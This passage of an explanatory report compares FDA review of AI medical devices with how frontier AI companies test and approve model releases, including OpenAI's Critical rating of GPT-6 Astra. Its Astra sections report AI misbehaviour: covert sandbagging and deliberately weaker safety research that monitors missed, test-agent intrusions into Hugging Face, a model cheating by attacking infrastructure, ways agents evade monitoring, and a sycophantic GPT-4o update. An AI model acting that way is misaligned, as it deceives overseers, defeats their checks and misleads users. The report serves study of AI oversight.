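Once IDx-DR was on the market, rivals could use the 510(k) route, but they still ran trials. EyeArt was cleared in 2020 after a prospective trial with 655 participants, according to Innolitics' *K200667 · Eyenuk, Inc*, a copy of the FDA summary. AEYE-DS followed in 2022 with a study of 531 people. It comfortably passed its acceptance thresholds, which Innolitics' *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc* gives as 82% for sensitivity (finding the disease) and 87% for specificity (avoiding false alarms). The sensitivity threshold was lower than IDx-DR's, and the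 specificity threshold was higher.

A chain of equivalence can therefore pass down a good standard as well as a gap. When FDA accepts a new type of device through De Novo, it can set "special controls", requirements that later devices of that type must also meet. A trial may still be used to support a product that has since changed. FDA cleared an updated IDx-DR in 2021 without new clinical data. Innolitics' *K203629 · Digital Diagnostics, Inc* shows that the company relied on software tests and a usability study, and referred reviewers back to the 2018 trial. Relying on the earlier trial is reasonable if the update affects only how staff take the photographs, but less so if it changes how the software reads them.

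### Planning changes in advance

AI developers often want to retrain a product on new data, and a retrained model can behave differently on any patient. Ordinarily, a developer must make a new submission to FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress authorized FDA to approve planned changes in advance instead. The developer describes them in a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews together with the device.

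FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers all three routes. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

The December 2024 edition of the FDA guidance says the maker should list a limited number of specific changes that it can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

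For each change, the protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The test data must be separate from the training data, and the acceptance criteria must be fixed beforehand. If the new version fails and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and not release the change. The maker must also compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. This addresses the problem of small losses adding up across updates, at least within one company's product.

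The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. It must also cover how the changes affect one another and what happens if the maker introduces all of them. For example, retraining a model and adding a new scanner might each be harmless alone, but the retrained model might do badly on the new scanner's images.

FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical products:

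| Product | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity within a preset margin of the original | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
| Skin lesion analyzer for doctors | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version directly to patients |
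| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, if the maker has to change the method for establishing the correct answer |

In the strictest example, the ventilator maker's change was in the plan, but the maker didn't follow the protocol, so the advance permission no longer applied. Selling a device after a significant departure from the plan can break the law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or a court order.

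Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August edition also includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission. The company works through those questions, runs the tests and keeps the records itself. FDA has approved the tests and the criteria for passing them, but it doesn't normally see the results before the update reaches patients. This approach therefore relies on honest testing and on monitoring after release. It suits a product with a narrow purpose, and would be harder to apply to a frontier AI model whose new abilities nobody can list in advance.

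### What the recall studies found

If weak evidence lets bad products onto the market, devices without clinical studies should be recalled more often. Two studies have tested this and found differences in the same direction but of different sizes.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, many of them several times, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these events, 43% occurred within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Most of the 182 events involved errors in diagnosis or measurement.

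The researchers then estimated the odds of any recall, adjusting for the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of those with reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private ones (2.4 to 14.6).

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled:

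| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study had a raw recall rate three times as high as devices with one, but the difference was much smaller after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, their model gave a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as those with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect. Ren and colleagues still present missing information as a factor that raises the risk, because their test required only an 80% probability that the effect was above zero.

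Ren and colleagues may have controlled for too much. They adjusted for safety problems that users and manufacturers had reported after the device went on sale. If poor testing causes such problems and the problems cause recalls, this adjustment hides part of the effect of poor testing. Their statistical method is also designed to shrink weak associations toward zero. Lee and colleagues controlled for too little, leaving out an important difference between devices.

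That difference is hardware. In Ren and colleagues' data, 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone. A scanner can be recalled for a faulty lock or a cracked part that has nothing to do with AI. Software makers may also be more or less likely than device makers to run a clinical study, and either would distort a comparison that ignores hardware.

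Lee and colleagues suggest that the higher odds of recall for publicly traded companies may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. They say this needs more research, and they could not test it with their data because they did not measure how fast any company developed its product, or compare companies before and after they sold shares to the public. They also did not adjust for the number of units sold. Public companies accounted for 53% of the devices but 99% of the recalled units, and a fault is more likely to be found in a product that thousands of hospitals use. Hardware could also explain part of the difference, if large public companies make most of the scanners. In Ren and colleagues' figures, the unadjusted odds of recall were about 6.4 times as high for devices with hardware, which is similar to the gap between public and private companies.

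Recalls are also an imperfect measure of whether a product was ready. Companies start most of them voluntarily, so a careful company may have more. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) found that software design caused 42% of 162 recalls of AI devices, compared with 7% of recalls of other 510(k) devices. That category includes ordinary bugs, such as one in Lin and colleagues' list that could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans. A product that misses one tumor in eight may never be recalled if its maker said it would miss that many.

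### Do patients do better?

Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market by December 5, 2025. Only three of the trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life, and most of the rest measured accuracy. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials.

The count probably misses some outcome trials, because the researchers took trial registrations from links in FDA's summary pages and could easily have overlooked a trial that began after clearance. Even if the true number were ten times as high, about 98% of the devices would have no such trial. For some products, such as one that measures the angle of a bone, an outcome trial would be excessive.

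An accurate AI product doesn't necessarily benefit patients. A system that finds diabetic eye disease helps only if the patient then sees a specialist and gets treatment. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, notes that most evidence on AI for this disease still concerns accuracy rather than what happens to patients.

The MASAI trial in Sweden provides stronger evidence. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women having breast screening to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest.

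Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include tumors that the earlier screening missed. The rates, published in January 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI screening was no worse than the standard procedure.

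MASAI has a major advantage over a 510(k) comparison because it tested both the software and the decision to use one radiologist instead of two against existing care. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years. The result might not apply to a hospital that used the same software but ignored its risk scores.

### A sepsis alarm without FDA review

Some medical software never goes through this process. Epic included a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the electronic records software it supplies to many American hospitals. The FDA had not reviewed the model, but Abulibdeh and colleagues report that more than half of US hospitals adopted it.

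When researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their hospital's patients in 2021, it missed 67% of those with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. About 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis. In 1,000 stays, the model would raise 180 alerts and catch about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases, so about seven in eight alerts would be false. Doctors who get that many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

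Epic objected that customers were supposed to tune the model to their own hospital and the researchers had not. It revised the model the next year and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. If the model worked only after local tuning, somebody had to check it in each hospital, and no outside body made sure this happened. One hospital's results can't establish how the model performed everywhere. But a trial at several sites with a preset threshold, like IDx-DR's, would have had a good chance of revealing the problem before thousands of doctors saw the alerts.

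### The case for lighter review

Strict review also has drawbacks for patients. MASAI enrolled its first participants in 2021 and reported its main result almost five years later, and AI software can go through many versions in that time. If every product needed such a trial, small companies might never bring useful products to market, and clinics without specialists would wait longest for tools like IDx-DR. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay access, discourage investment and favor foreign competitors. The Chamber is a business federation whose members include companies that would have to pay for the trials.

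The known harm is also small. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports for the 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The low count is less reassuring than it seems, because somebody has to connect a harm to the software before they can report it. If a program fails to flag a tumor and the radiologist misses it too, the case looks like any other missed cancer.

Lee and colleagues propose a compromise in which clearance would expire unless the company produced confirming data. Patients would get the product sooner, and the company would have a reason to finish the study. The regulator would have to be willing to withdraw a product that hospitals had come to depend on.

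### The 2026 proposals

Generative AI makes the choice harder. IDx-DR answers one question, so a trial can measure how often it is right. A chatbot that discusses symptoms can give an unlimited variety of answers, and no single pair of thresholds covers them. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked how it should assess the risks of such products, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

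The paper proposes rating a product by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A program that explains a diagnosis to a patient would rank lower than one that can order treatment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this basic approach but wants FDA to refine it and not apply it to software that isn't legally a medical device.

Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies were among those who responded. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counted more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question whether the FDA has authority over a device that can do a doctor's job. The agency regulates products, while American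 states license doctors, so a sufficiently capable chatbot could fall under both systems or neither.

RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has separately proposed that Congress create specific rules for AI models that academic hospitals build and use themselves. The rules would give these models some oversight without regulating them as commercial devices.

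In the European Union, most medical AI needs approval from a "notified body", an organization that a national government has authorized to check products. The EU's AI Act was due to add requirements for data quality, human oversight and record-keeping. Manufacturers had complained about having to satisfy two overlapping laws, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed that most of the AI Act's requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission could add AI requirements to the medical device rules later, but until it did, notified bodies would check AI products mostly against rules written for devices in general. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

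## How do AI companies decide that a frontier model is ready for release?

No American agency has to approve a frontier AI model before its release. The company that builds the model decides which abilities would make it dangerous, tests for them, chooses the safeguards and approves the release. For the most severe risks, it follows a safety framework, a policy that the company writes, publishes and can revise.

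### Three safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same basic method. Each names abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, tests new models for them, and requires stronger safeguards once a model has them. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

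| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities that trigger safeguards | Helping to make known chemical or biological weapons; helping to make new ones; sabotage by the model itself; automating research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; undermining human control |
| How the company tests | Experts weigh all the evidence, with no fixed list of tests | Benchmarks with provisional pass marks, then expert assessment | "Early warning" tests that should sound an alert before a model reaches the threshold |
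| What it must show | How much risk remains, and why the benefits justify it | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | An adequate safety case for each threshold the model has reached |
| Who recommends | The experts who draft the risk report | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees | The staff who write the safety case |
| Who signs | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leadership | A corporate governance body |
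| Who can object | Staff, through anonymous reports; in some cases the board and a separate trust | The board, which can reverse a decision | The governance body, by rejecting the safety case |
| Use inside the company | Covered for the riskiest models | Covered at the highest risk level | Covered for large-scale use of models that reach the research thresholds |

Anthropic's framework has no threshold for hacking skill alone, though the company has other policies for risks outside the framework. In April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete a simulated attack on a small company network, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026).

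Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, but in 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out that the model had, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

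Anthropic rewrote its framework that month, then revised the definition of the same threshold in April and July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Under the July revision, a model that greatly speeds up research doesn't cross the threshold if something else slows the work enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which is a reasonable aim. Still, a threshold constrains a company less if the company can redefine it as its models get close.

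At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), decide whether its risk assessment is adequate. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. The board and the trust must approve in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that earlier versions of the policy had committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

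Anthropic publishes these risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release. It publishes a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. If only employees use the model, Anthropic must publish this analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Employees may therefore be using the model before outsiders can read why Anthropic thinks that is safe. At least 200 employees see the full reports, so people outside the small group that signs them can challenge the reasoning.

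In August 2025 xAI published a framework with numerical acceptance criteria. One was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with weapons. A number is easier to check than a "strong argument", but this one depends heavily on which requests the company includes in the test. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It called for keeping a high-risk model inside the company until safeguards had reduced the risk, and for stopping development if the risk was critical. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops the InternLM models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" at which a developer should suspend work.

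### Rating Astra "Critical"

OpenAI has two risk levels, High and Critical. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. The release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, shows how this process works in a hard case.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

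On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had recent reason for caution, because agents running a hacking test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it strengthened the isolation of its systems. It held back a larger training run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1 and released it on September 3.

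OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the rating. In ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it may have solved some tasks from memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws.

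OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary tools, and supervised it without helping. After 29 hours it broke into a widely used browser. The experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

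Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% to 39%. But Astra did not break into any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges. Seven failures are weak evidence that Astra can't solve Elite challenges, because if the challenges are independent, its true success rate on similar ones could be as high as 35%.

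The expert tests that OpenAI describes in detail cover one browser and one operating system, while the definition calls for "many" systems. OpenAI could probably have defended the lower rating, but it chose the higher one, which required more safeguards and a delay.

### When low scores are weak evidence

In the other two categories, OpenAI concluded from low scores that Astra had not reached the next level. It rated the model High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. The current tests for the Critical biological level stand in for the skills needed to design a dangerous pathogen, and Astra fell short on all four. In one, it had to predict how well modified virus shells would package their genetic material, and it scored 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600. OpenAI calls its pass marks preliminary and based some of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

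A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

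This weakens the ratings that depend on Astra failing tests, but not the cyber rating, because Astra scored high on those tests. At release, OpenAI's evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that Astra had also done worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research, and 16% when similar work was presented as improving AI capabilities. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference.

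OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for sandbagging. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that sandbagging is one of the framework's "research categories", which cover risks that OpenAI doesn't yet understand or can't yet test well. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

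### The safeguards

OpenAI had to address the danger that somebody could use Astra to attack a hospital or a power grid, and the danger that Astra could break into a system nobody had told it to attack.

OpenAI's first protection against misuse was to train Astra to refuse harmful requests. It tested the model with a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around this training. Astra refused 91.5% of those about hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Even so, if each of these prompts had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also monitors conversations while Astra is responding. A fast classifier picks out those about hacking or biology, and a second model reads them and can block the answer. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests.

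Four private companies tried to jailbreak the combined system. OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt, which ordinary attackers wouldn't know. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and the company says it addressed them. Those searches used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours, counting only the model under attack. These results are good evidence that breaking the safeguards takes effort. But OpenAI expects that some jailbreaks will always exist, so it can't claim that misuse is impossible.

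To test for the second danger, OpenAI used a scenario based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never tried. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

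These results probably reflect a real improvement, though in a later comparison Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognized a test in 8.8% of the simulated tasks. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in customers' work and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs alongside the model, so Astra may do some damage before the monitor intervenes. In one of the company's programming interfaces, the monitor can detect a problem but can't automatically pause the conversation. Inside OpenAI, Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before any employees could use it, and only some had access at first. The monitors there can page staff, who can stop the work.

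### Approval and access

OpenAI's staff presented the evidence about safeguards in an internal report, which the system card summarizes for the public. The Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. As at Waymo, the people who approved the release work for the company that stood to gain from it.

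Outsiders can read the summary but not the full report, which contains details that could help attackers. That is a legitimate reason to withhold it, but outsiders then can't check how the group weighed the remaining risk. Whether the risk has been "sufficiently minimized" is also a judgment, with no numerical limit like those the FAA sets for aircraft failures. A number would be hard to defend because nobody knows how many skilled attackers will try to misuse Astra or how often they will succeed.

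OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities more than the model as a whole. The public got a version with all the safeguards on. Advanced security work was at first open only to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through a program called Daybreak Blue for verified defenders. The difference is large:

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a trial attack to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
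| Simulated attacks to test an organization's defenses | 7.4% | 76.9% |

OpenAI's staged rollout resembles a limit on a driverless car's operating conditions. It addresses the problem that defenders need many of the same hacking abilities as attackers. It works only if OpenAI can tell who is a defender and if attackers don't take over a trusted account. Individual members must turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue.

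The approved uses soon expanded. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra. In November, it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What the British test added

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results for both versions of Astra on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and that nobody had planted a way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

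Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model hacked a test network in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. These results imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. The test was easier than a real attack because no security team was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

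The AI Security Institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. The result provides much less support for the decision to release Astra, because the testers had turned the cyber safeguards off. OpenAI argued that the safeguards would keep this ability from attackers, and Zero Energy didn't test that. The result does show how important the safeguards are, because somebody who got past them, or stole the model and removed them, would have a cheap and capable hacking tool.

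The results also came three months after Astra's release. Before release, the institute had examined whether Astra could evade monitoring and found that it could do much more reasoning than Sol without writing it down. Without any written reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the math problems that take people 31 minutes, while Sol could solve about half of those that take people under four minutes. But the institute had limited time and did not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no claim about whether the model would evade monitors in practice.

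### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually get a short period with a model and whatever information its developer chooses to share. Two companies have announced broader access for some testers. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

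| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| The company's rights | To require narrow redactions | To redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The METR staff have similar access but less power, because a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can restrict what the bank does, and METR doesn't report to one. Under both companies' frameworks, executives make the release decision, so an evaluator who thinks a model is unsafe can warn the public but can't block the release.

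A warning can still change what a company does. Before these agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the testing began, they also found that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error during training. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as Astra. A tester who could only prompt the finished model would probably have missed that gap.

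Anthropic's framework provides for outside review of its risk reports but rarely requires it. A review is mandatory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. It is also mandatory if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the conclusions. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report and can publish their criticisms. But Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of receiving the report, and doesn't yet require them to finish before the board and the trust consider it.

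### What the law requires

Companies wrote their frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers then built on them. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. This table covers those laws and a similar one in Illinois:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for the largest developers | Does it limit how dangerous a released model may be? |
|---|---|---|---|
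| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Evaluate models; assess and reduce "systemic" risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Partly; risks must be reduced, but the act gives no specific limit |

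The California law makes a voluntary promise enforceable. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. If OpenAI had released Astra without the safeguards its framework requires, the state could have sought a fine. But a company can satisfy the law by following a weak framework, and a company that finds its framework too strict can publish a new one with an explanation.

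New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have set a safety standard similar to the one for driverless cars, but the state dropped it when it amended the law to resemble California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. By comparison, Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million under one of its 737 MAX contracts if the FAA required simulator training.

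Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Audits should make it harder for a company to depart from its framework unnoticed. But an auditor who checks compliance with a framework can't add a limit that the framework lacks, as the audit of Waymo's safety case program showed.

The European rules go further by requiring developers to reduce risks as well as publish a plan. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, a developer must set its own limits on acceptable risk in advance, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds them. It must also normally use independent evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

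The code has already affected what companies write down. It requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for all four, although the Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for manipulation or loss of control.

The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European rules, like the three state laws, do not require a regulator's approval before release, so the Commission would normally use this power on a model that was already available.

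## Has competition changed how AI companies make release decisions?

If a company doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a frontier model, it can respond to a rival by testing for less time, accepting weaker evidence, publishing less, or rewriting its own rules. There are documented cases of all four, but the sources vary in quality. A company's admission against its own interest is strong evidence. A published document shows what a rule was or when a report appeared, but often not the company's reasons. Press reports based on anonymous employees are the hardest to check, though they may be the only way to learn that a company rushed its tests.

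| What changed | Case | Kind of source | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One week for GPT-4o's main risk tests (2024) | Press report; an OpenAI representative confirmed the week | A launch date |
| Time | Days instead of months to test new models (2025) | Press report | Competition |
| Judgment | A flattering update to GPT-4o (2025) | Company admission | Good test results |
| Disclosure | Late safety reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 (2025) | Documents | For Gemini, its "experimental" status |
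| Rules | OpenAI's clause about rivals' releases (2025) | Document | A rival's weaker safeguards |
| Rules | The end of Anthropic's commitment to pause (2026) | Document and company admission | Competition, weak regulation and inconclusive tests |

### Less time for testing

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, and the company's leaders wanted to launch the model in May 2024. According to a Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the Sun Journal, testers had to fit the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week. Three people told the Post that some safety team members felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

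A representative of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and this was "just not the best way to do it". The representative spoke anonymously, so this is not quite a formal admission. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. OpenAI also says more than 70 external experts helped assess the model's risks.

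The team had prepared for the short schedule by doing practice runs, booking evaluators in several cities, and agreeing on a fallback with OpenAI's leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This safeguard allowed OpenAI to keep its date without releasing a model that had failed, but it depended on a week being long enough to find a problem. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results.

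OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future. Eleven months after the GPT-4o launch, the Financial Times reported that testing time had shrunk from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had also become less thorough. TechBriefly (2025) reports that some testers had less than a week with the o3 model. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, and discovered some of its concerning capabilities only after two months. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

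These four articles repeat the same investigation, so they are one source. It is still the most direct report that competition shortened safety testing, because the people interviewed linked the two. The two-month delay with GPT-4 is also a specific reason to think a week could be too short.

OpenAI defended itself by saying that it had automated much of the testing. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported. Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. A small update may well need less testing than GPT-4 did. But automated tests can only look for problems that someone has thought of, and the testers' complaint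 was partly about thoroughness. OpenAI sometimes allowed more time. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, it had outside experts review its risk methods over several weeks.

### The update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

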